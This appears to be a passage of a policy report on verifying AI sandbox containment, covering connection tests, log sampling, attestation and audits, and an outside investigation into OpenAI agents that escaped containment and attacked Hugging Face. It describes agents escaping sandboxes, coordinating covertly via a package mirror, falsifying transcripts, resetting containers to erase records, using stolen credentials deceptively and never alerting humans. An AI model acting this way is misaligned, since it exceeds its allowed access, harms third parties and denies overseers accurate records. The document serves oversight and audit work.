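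## How an outsider can test a containment claim

A verifier who has a developer's configuration and logs still has to check whether they are accurate and complete. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how much the verifier has to trust the developer. Reading documents requires the most trust, and evidence from victims requires the least. The methods also differ in what they can show, since testing the environment can reveal how an agent might get out, while transcripts and outside evidence can reveal whether one did.

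### Reading the documents

The verifier gets the network diagram, the test plan, the prompts and reports of earlier incidents, and ideally a safety case like those OpenAI wants for training runs. It compares these documents with one another and asks staff how each statement was confirmed and by whom. For example, if a shared service appears in the diagram but not in the list of openings, somebody has to explain why.

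Reviewing a developer's document can expose gaps in its reasoning, but it can't show that the test environment matches its description. For their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal document, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even if they could publish freely, reviewers with only a document would have no way of noticing that a machine described as offline was online.

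### Comparing the settings with the running system

The verifier gets read-only access to the live environment, or watches while staff export its settings. The verifier then compares the firewall rules, network routes, credentials and software versions with the written configuration. The verifier should choose which machines to inspect, since a developer could otherwise offer only its best-configured ones.

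The comparison reveals mistakes and undocumented changes if the verifier inspects the environment the evaluation will use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessments of leading AI companies, warns against checking a trial configuration and assuming the live system is the same. It also recommends that auditors repeat a sample of the developer's evaluations to confirm that the developer ran them as described.

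A configuration can match its documentation and still be unsafe. The software may have an unknown flaw, or parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as with OpenAI's offline containers and the online mirror they shared.

### Testing connections from inside

In a connection test, the verifier sets up its own server on the internet. It then runs commands inside the environment, with the same permissions as the agent, to try to contact that server, and checks whether anything arrives.

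A verifier that sees its message arrive at its own server, outside the test, knows that it has reached the real internet. This avoids a mistake made by one of Anthropic's internal research models, which, according to Anthropic, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a full replica. The verifier should also run the same test from a machine that it knows is online, because a broken test would show no connection even if there were one.

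The test has to cover every machine the agent could reach, including the targets, since an agent that breaks into a target can use the target's connections. It also has to cover different kinds of traffic. In the escape of 20 September, OpenAI's model sent questions out through the service that looks up network addresses, so a test that only tried to load web pages might have missed this route. To check whether runs are isolated from one another, the verifier can use one container to leave a harmless marker in a shared service, then look for it from another container.

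If the verifier can send a message out of the environment, the claim of isolation is false. A failed attempt shows only that the routes the verifier tried were blocked at that time, but the test is easy enough to automate and repeat before every run. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the environment's isolation before each evaluation.

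### Attacking the environment

A connection test tries routes out of the sandbox that somebody has already thought of. In a commissioned attack, specialists or a capable model look for new routes, with more time than a connection test takes and preferably with access to the sandbox's source code.

Under Anthropic's practices for these partners, the model about to be tested first analyses the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, in an environment that has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

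Anthropic recommends extensive trial attacks on the containment, because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping in any one run. Twenty trial attacks would have only about a 2% chance of revealing the weakness, but the chance that at least one agent escapes during 5,000 runs is over 99%.

A successful attack proves that the environment has a weakness, but an unsuccessful one shows only that these attackers didn't find one in the time they had. If the attacker is a model, it may also have deliberately held back, so the verifier should give it a practice sandbox with a known weakness and check whether it reports the weakness.

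Inside knowledge helps human attackers a great deal. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI, where they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Within about three weeks, they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The exercise tested monitoring rather than a sandbox, but an outsider without the code would probably have needed much longer to find such a flaw.

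### Sampling transcripts and network logs

Transcripts and logs show what agents did in past runs. The verifier needs a complete list of those runs and has to choose for itself which ones to examine. It can check the list against records of computing use, since a run missing from the list will still have used processors.

Reading a small random sample of transcripts works well for detecting common behaviour. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so a verifier who read a random sample of 20 transcripts would have had about an 85% chance of seeing at least one of them. Sampling is nearly useless for rare escapes. Anthropic's first search found six escaping runs among 141,006. A verifier who read a random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

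The verifier is more likely to catch a misconfiguration by sampling runs from every test environment, because a misconfiguration tends to affect all the runs in the same environment. Network logs are easier to search in full than transcripts, since software can flag every connection to an address that isn't on the permitted list, however the agent described its actions. But if a permitted service forwards a request to the internet, the logs may show only an ordinary request to that service.

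### Evidence that the developer does not control

Victims, cloud companies, package registries and code-hosting sites keep their own records. Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, a public registry. Anthropic says PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. A verifier could compare PyPI's records of the upload and removal with the transcript Anthropic later published.

A verifier could also look for escapes that nobody has noticed. The developer would supply the internet addresses its test machines use, and the verifier would ask large services whether they had seen unexpected activity from those addresses. Some services might refuse to share these records without a legal order. The method would also miss agents that work through somebody else's computer, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face from a hacked application.

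Outside evidence is the hardest kind for a developer to fake. A single reliable record from a victim can disprove a claim that no model escaped, but a lack of such records doesn't prove the claim, because victims may not notice anything, as in Anthropic's first cases.

### What hardware attestation can prove

Inspecting thousands of machines by hand is impractical. Hardware attestation can help, because a chip in each machine signs a statement of what software the machine is running.

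As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of software before running it. The fingerprint is a short string that changes if anybody alters the software. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old signed response. A chip in the machine signs the fingerprints and the number with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the fingerprints with those of the approved configuration.

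A valid statement shows that the machine started with the approved software, but not that the software is safe, because an unknown flaw leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Attestation at startup may also miss later changes, and it doesn't cover a firewall or a shared server unless those also have chips that sign statements. It is therefore most useful together with the other methods. The verifier can attack one machine thoroughly and use attestation to confirm that the rest are identical.

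*Frontier AI Auditing* includes hardware attestation only in its most demanding type of audit, which it considers infeasible today. That audit would include destroying some of the chips to look for tampering. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has already used similar hardware in a more modest way. It has worked with Anthropic and AISI on evaluations inside protected areas of Nvidia chips, where the developer and the tester can each keep their material secret from the other. So far they have done this only with small systems that are not in commercial use.

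### The methods applied to two failures

The table shows whether each method would have exposed the faults behind the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents.

| Method | Anthropic's test machines, thought to be offline | OpenAI's package mirror, with an unknown flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | No. Both companies believed the machines were offline | Not the flaw, but a full diagram would have shown that the mirror was online and that many runs shared it |
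| Comparing settings | Probably, if the verifier inspected the contractor's environment | Not the flaw, but it would have shown that many workloads used the same credential |
| Connection test | Very probably | Not the route to the internet, but a marker test would have shown that runs could communicate |
| Commissioned attack | Almost certainly | Possibly, with enough time |
| Sampling records | Yes from network logs, but probably not from a small sample of transcripts | Yes, once agents were misusing the mirror heavily |
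| Outside evidence | Not at first | Yes, because Hugging Face detected the attack |
| Hardware attestation | Only if it covered the network settings | No |

In Anthropic's case, the whole problem was an open connection. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. An automated attempt to contact an outside server would have tested that layer in seconds and very probably revealed the open connection. The test could still have missed it if the tester had picked the wrong machine or skipped the contractor's environment.

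The unknown flaw made OpenAI's mirror a harder case, but the agents could send one another messages without using the flaw. METR explains that the permissions for installing packages were enough, and it understands that the mirror's software isn't explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate. A verifier could have discovered this channel without any hacking by leaving a marker from one container and looking for it from another.

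The contents of the mirror also showed that something was wrong. In an initial inspection of the part that agents had used as a message board, METR judged that fewer than 5% of the entries other than messages looked like ordinary use. Reading a few dozen of those entries would have been enough to raise an alarm. However, the copy METR inspected dates from 20 July, after the attack, and the mirror may have looked much more normal in May.

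### When the agent may have altered the records

A transcript is weaker evidence if the agent could change it. OpenAI's agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one case METR describes, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. Instead, the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST", and the command returned at once.

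The verifier has to establish whether the agent could write to each record. An agent can often edit a log inside its own container, but it is much less likely to be able to change a network log on a separate machine for which it has no credentials. If the transcript shows a harmless command but the network log shows a large transfer at the same moment, the verifier should trust the network log.

This comparison needs exact times. The transcripts that METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Exact times can also reveal a false entry directly, such as when a command that should take a minute is recorded as finishing immediately.

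A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible because each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the verifier every few minutes, nobody can rebuild the chain without the verifier noticing. But the log doesn't reveal whether an entry was false when the system wrote it. OpenAI's agents produced such false entries, so the verifier would still need a second record to compare with the log.

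Copying records early, before an agent gains more control, also helps. By 19 July, agents had administrator permissions on the computers running OpenAI's mirror, and METR studied a copy of the message board made a day later. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board but can't rule it out.

Resetting a container erases recent activity from the transcript, and some agents tried to trigger resets for this reason. METR saw no evidence that they succeeded during the period it investigated. A verifier should count a gap in the transcript as time for which it has no evidence, rather than as time without an escape, and should say which of its conclusions would still hold if the transcripts were false.

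### Levels of assurance

How much of this work is worth doing depends on how confident the verifier needs to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance (AAL). The paper appeared in January 2026, before the public knew of the escapes, and covers a company's safety and security in general. The last column applies its levels to containment.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | Expected to be feasible | Likely result for containment |
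|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of the model, some internal documents | Already feasible | Finds contradictions in the documents but takes most of the developer's claims on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, incident records, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 | Finds careless mistakes in the environments it samples |
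| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Finds most mistakes and most concealment, but may miss unknown flaws in software |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Signed statements from hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 | Finds deliberate deception, but may miss entirely new ways of evading checks |

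The paper stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An AAL-1 audit would probably not have exposed Anthropic's open connection, because it does not involve checking documents against practice. An AAL-2 audit could have, but only if the auditors had included Irregular's environment in their sample. No level guarantees that auditors will find an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's mirror. A much cheaper connection test would have served Anthropic better than a general audit that left out the contractor's network. For containment, the choice of tests therefore matters at least as much as the overall level.

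The outside assessors OpenAI announced in November will get a lot of access, including to source code, model checkpoints and monitoring systems. But their tasks, as ITPro describes them, concern the models' behaviour and how well OpenAI monitors it, and none directly tests whether a sandbox can contain a model.

Security standards for AI developers have a similar gap. In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by how capable an attacker a developer could stop from stealing its model weights. Many of the measures that protect weights, such as restricting outgoing traffic, also help contain a model. But a company could protect its weights very well and still leave a test machine connected to the internet, as long as that machine held nothing worth stealing.

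### How long a check stays valid

Every check describes the environment at a single point in time. Staff can change a firewall rule the next day, a software update can introduce a flaw, and a new model may find a weakness that the last one missed.

The last of these can happen even if nobody changes the environment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls securing test environments alone a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. If she is right about the pace, passing an attack test in January is weak evidence that a sandbox will contain a new model in July.

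A result can go out of date before it is published. The pilot review at OpenAI assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while the company was already expanding it. METR and Redwood Research announced their findings on 22 October. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Readers therefore learned about weaknesses in an old version of the system and had to rely on OpenAI's account of the new one. They would have learned more if the reviewers had made a short second visit to test the fixes.

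*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Governance might need a review once or twice a year, while events such as training runs and incidents would trigger their own reviews. Software would monitor fast-changing settings continuously. For a cyber evaluation, this could mean running a connection test before every run, comparing the settings after any change to the network or a shared service, and commissioning an attack on the containment before testing a much stronger model.

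The paper also proposes certificates that lapse when conditions change. A certificate for a sandbox would name the model, software versions and network settings it covers. Similarly, an aviation organisation has to seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. Deciding which changes matter is difficult, because AI companies change their systems so often that a strict rule could cancel a certificate every day. For containment, the rule can be fairly simple. A new outside connection, shared service or reachable credential, or a stronger model, would suspend the certificate until somebody repeats the relevant test, but a new task under the same settings would not.

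If somebody opens a connection by mistake during a long run, it can do harm before anyone checks again. Long runs with capable models therefore need a monitor that repeats the connection test every few minutes and stops the run if a message gets out. The verifier also has to test the monitor, by opening a harmless connection without warning and timing how long the run takes to stop.

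## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They also published the terms they worked under, so readers can tell which of OpenAI's claims the investigators could check.

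### The terms

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation formally covered, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, which is why press accounts describe a single week. OpenAI told the investigators that an agent first gained administrator access to its package mirror on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Checking the claim about 26 June was outside the investigation's scope.

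The investigators could answer seven questions about this period: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test contributed to their behaviour. Six resemble questions that METR had published the day before the agreement, in a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to METR, OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym.

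All seven questions concern the agents and their test. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs, as well as the extent of the security damage. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask why staff let the run continue after the alarm of 27 June, even though the alarm fell within the period they covered. The agents' later compromise of OpenAI's systems, between 13 and 19 July, was also out of scope.

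OpenAI paid no fee, in line with METR's policy, but it gave the investigators free credits for running its models. They used about $400,000 worth in six days. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could process text, from 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. An outside investigator without such help would need a large budget just to search the evidence.

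The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, which could include almost everything in the transcripts. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures on the size of its experiments and some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

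The investigators stated at the top of their report that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement can't restore missing information, but readers could take its absence or a change in its wording as a warning. These terms were better than those of an earlier review, which METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish. That review examined how OpenAI had tested whether people could retrain one of its open models for dangerous uses.

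### How more data changed the findings

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. On that visit, from 29 to 31 July, it gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A full copy of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

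On 3 August the investigators proposed that OpenAI give them a much broader set of records, but offered to continue without it if their report could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing records, saying it would need substantial time to assemble the rest. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had put the records together.

During this visit they measured how much was missing. They picked messages from the board at random, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

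OpenAI then used a much simpler rule to collect about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected ExploitGym runs by the two models involved that mentioned the message board during the relevant week. On 15 and 16 August, the investigators checked 100 random messages against the enlarged collection and found the responsible agent for all but one.

How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as how many there were. A search for signs of intrusion finds activity that the developer already recognises as part of the attack. The later rule could also find agents that had used the board for something else, and another person with access to the same records could apply it to repeat the selection.

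The extra data changed the findings considerably. Until the last visit, the investigators thought a name that kept appearing on the board referred to a project phase. On that visit they learned that it belonged to an agent directing much of the other agents' work, and that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. A report based on the two days OpenAI first planned would have missed the falsification, and readers would have trusted the transcripts too much.

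### What the investigators found

The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

A single transcript would have shown little of this organisation. The agent whose name the investigators had misunderstood sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed its work on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that originated with it. The investigators could reconstruct these chains only by matching each message with the agents that wrote and read it.

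The investigators also corrected the public account of the motive. In July OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as primarily seeking information about the scoring system and about 30 as primarily seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlapped.

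The agents generally knew that they were doing something unintended. In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found many agents that recognised this and none that concluded the attack was part of the task. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried, so OpenAI could not have relied on its agents to report the escape.

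The 96 transcripts known to contain falsified entries make up about 7% of the collection, though the investigators expect the true share to be somewhat higher. The cases they saw were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators found no case where an agent managed to rewrite an older entry, but more extensive falsification might have been harder to detect.

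### What could be missing or wrong

Some evidence was gone before the investigators arrived. OpenAI says that when it replaced its package mirror on 6 July, it erased the messages agents had left there. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, but they could not check this. Replacing the mirror was a sensible repair, but an archived copy would have let outsiders examine the earlier messages.

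The record after 7 July also has gaps. Most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, often because its container was reset, and some seem to end early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents also exchanged some files and messages outside the board, including through Hugging Face datasets.

The investigators couldn't read everything because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and one million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading. They relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. People read many of the messages and selected parts of the transcripts, but they couldn't check most of what the AI agents reported.

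The AI agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. For example, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as something harmless. The AI agent that summarised this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

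GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators attribute about 5% of the attacking agents to it and the rest to OpenAI's internal research model. They noticed no case in which it lied in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught one. Analyzing the evidence with a model closely related to the one under investigation is a weakness that more computing power can't fix.

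A model from another developer could have repeated part of the analysis, and people could have read the cases where the two models disagreed. Sending the transcripts to a competitor would raise confidentiality problems, and safeguards might block the work, as they did when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. OpenAI had to lift similar filters from GPT-5.6 Sol for the investigators. OpenAI could avoid the confidentiality problem by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines.

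Some findings depend on the AI agents more than others do. When an agent claims to have found the exact action that produced a message, a person can look up that action. The search found such an action for 93 of the 100 messages in the final test. Claims about motives are much less certain, because they depend on how a model interpreted long passages of reasoning that are hard even for people to follow.

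The investigators also lost access to the evidence whenever they left the building. They did much of the writing elsewhere and added some details that they could no longer check against the transcripts. For example, they describe an agent that agreed to risk its own run in an experiment for the benefit of the others, but they could not confirm that it went through with it.

METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this worry affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Readers can't tell which passages would have been different without these pressures.

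### Objections to OpenAI's control

In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of restricting the inquiry. He cited a New York Times report from early September that OpenAI had dictated the terms, provided data on only one week and limited other access. He asked whether the company had denied the investigators anything they requested, whether it had given them data on the hijacked German wiki, and whether they had unrestricted access to the prompts and logs for the entire operation.

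The investigators had already answered much of this in their report, two weeks before Blumenthal wrote. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each set of records. OpenAI did not provide the broader set they proposed on 3 August, but on 14 August it agreed to provide most of the records in their revised proposal. The agreement excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, so the investigators had no mandate to study the wiki.

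The investigation is more open to criticism for the dates it covered than for the investigators' access to transcripts from those dates. They eventually had nearly all the relevant transcripts from the week of the attack. But OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet on 26 May, six weeks before the main collection of transcripts begins, so the inquiry can't show whether the July attack was exceptional or the most serious of many similar episodes.

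OpenAI's reasons for the dates make sense for a study of one attack, since the period runs from an important step towards the attack to its end. Those reasons don't justify using the inquiry as evidence of how well OpenAI contains its tests in general, and the investigators didn't claim it showed this. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations and thanked OpenAI for sharing more data than it had first planned to.

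Besides controlling the dates, OpenAI decided whether to invite anyone, supplied the evidence and the model used to analyse it, and could refuse access after the next incident. The findings may still be true, and several are embarrassing for OpenAI. But a developer with more to hide could offer a shorter visit or none, while an investigator with legal powers would not need an invitation. Blumenthal used the episode to argue for mandatory independent audits, which his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require.

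He also warned that a similar investigation may be harder next time. The inquiry depended heavily on agents writing out their reasoning in words that people and other models could read. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable" when it released the model in September. He said safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for this inquiry, had warned that technical changes in Astra could make such investigations more difficult. Investigators would then learn less about why an agent acted as it did, even from complete transcripts.

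### How the access compares with a full investigation

METR's proposal of 28 July was much more ambitious than the inquiry that followed. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to systematically record incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

A full investigation would establish what the agents did and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. It would also look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would reliably remove it. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

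The table compares what METR says such work requires with what the three investigators had at OpenAI.

| What a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly all the relevant transcripts from one week, with small gaps |
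| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| For the most thorough work, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

The most serious gap in the investigation is probably that the investigators could not run the model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company. But without running the model, nobody can test whether it would behave the same way if all its tasks had solutions, or whether a proposed fix works.

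An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases. That training might explain why so many agents accepted assignments from agents they had never encountered. Researchers could test this by giving the model requests from unknown agents in a sealed simulation and comparing its behaviour with that of a version trained without the collaboration exercises. The result would help OpenAI decide whether to change the training or concentrate on keeping agents apart.

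OpenAI encrypted the model, so the company could presumably restore it for a supervised experiment. OpenAI would have to contain this experiment better than it contained the original test, with no shared services or outside connections. The investigators would also need to bring their own test scenarios, because OpenAI's might miss the conditions that triggered the behaviour.

### Which claims the inquiry verified

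The investigation strongly supports the central account of what the agents did. Other claims depend on OpenAI's statements or were not investigated.

| Claim | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate communicated and attacked Hugging Face together | Verified | The transcripts match messages on the board |
| An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack | Largely verified | The transcripts support this, but a few agents may have used other models |
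| The attack ended on 13 July | Supported | The transcripts and Hugging Face's account agree that the agents lost access then |
| OpenAI did not redact the transcripts it supplied | Not verified | OpenAI's assurance. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction |
| No agent had administrator access to the mirror before 26 June | Not verified | OpenAI's statement |
| The technical details of the damage at Hugging Face are accurate | Not verified | The investigators relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts for some of them |
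| OpenAI's repairs and new monitoring would prevent another attack | Not examined | Out of scope |

OpenAI's August report does not independently confirm the verified claims. It drew partly on the investigators' work, and both reports used OpenAI's records. Hugging Face's logs are a better check because OpenAI did not control them.

The inquiry also can't establish an escape rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but redacted some of the figures. If it launched at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But OpenAI selected the final collection by searching for agents that used the message board, so the count could omit agents that escaped without using it.

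## Who could act as verifier

METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited them. Security companies, licensed auditors, government institutes and a proposed federal accident investigator could also check containment claims, and some of them would not need an invitation. Six requirements help to compare them:

- Independence of money and appointment. A developer should not be able to reward a favourable finding or punish a harsh one through fees, other business or its choice of the next verifier.
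- Power to obtain evidence. The verifier needs configurations, transcripts, network logs and conversations with staff, even when the developer would prefer to refuse.
- Technical skill. Somebody has to attack sandboxes and search millions of transcripts competently.
- Freedom to publish. The verifier should decide on its own conclusions and be able to tell readers what it could not check.
- Protection of secrets. The verifier's files may contain unpatched flaws, working credentials and victims' private data.
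- Secure testing of its own. A verifier that runs capable models can cause an escape itself.

### Commercial evaluators

Developers already pay outside companies to build and run some of their cyber evaluations. Irregular supplied the environments for the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside systems. ComplexDiscovery also describes a separate incident involving OpenAI's models, which OpenAI reported on 4 August. Irregular is based in Tel Aviv and counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients. In September 2025 it raised $80 million at a reported valuation of $450 million.

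Irregular attributes the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases to the same fault in its test environment. PBS reports that after Anthropic's disclosure, Irregular called for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem". On 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported Irregular's assurance that there were no "current open issues". Irregular had already warned Google by then, but Google's case stayed out of the news for another six weeks. The assurance may well have been accurate, because a fixed fault is no longer open, but readers could not learn from it that Google was also affected. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, as contractors often do to their clients, and this duty makes them poorly placed to inform the public.

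In its July post, Anthropic describes outside partners as a source of "independent, third-party assessments of our models". A company like Irregular can independently judge how well a model hacks, but not how well an environment it built contains the model, because it would be checking its own work.

Anthropic conducted its July review with Irregular, which was also investigating on its own. The company that built a network usually knows where to look for a fault, so working together probably saved time. But the two companies had misunderstood each other about the internet connection, and both have an interest in how the public sees that mistake. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible way to get things fixed, but it leaves outsiders unsure who was supposed to check the connection.

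A security company could verify environments it did not help build. For example, Irregular could test a sandbox that OpenAI built, and one of Irregular's competitors could test a sandbox that Irregular built. Both companies would have the necessary skill, but they would also want future contracts from the developer.

### Embedded evaluators and their access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He wrote that they would report incidents and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, and he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

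Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, but the argument is sound because OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that led the attack.

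Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. These exclusions should matter little for verifying containment, because checking a sandbox requires network settings, logs and transcripts. The exclusion of privileged information could matter more if Anthropic's lawyers direct the company's inquiry into an escape.

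Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrowly defined work and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI chose the run and the topics, and none of the four organisations is assigned to test whether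 a sandbox contains a model.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that employee-level access brings more material than six people can read. Verifying containment is a narrower job than auditing a whole company. Six people could automate a connection test and run it before every cyber evaluation, but they would have to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts afterwards as well, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

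### What embedded evaluators can publish

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

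The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. This might protect secrets, but an engineer is less likely to tell an outsider that a monitor was switched off if a colleague is listening. Another measure was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so applying this ban to whole organisations would leave some developers without a good evaluator. Applying it only to individual staff would do less damage.

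The terms METR obtained at Anthropic are better than those reports suggested. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

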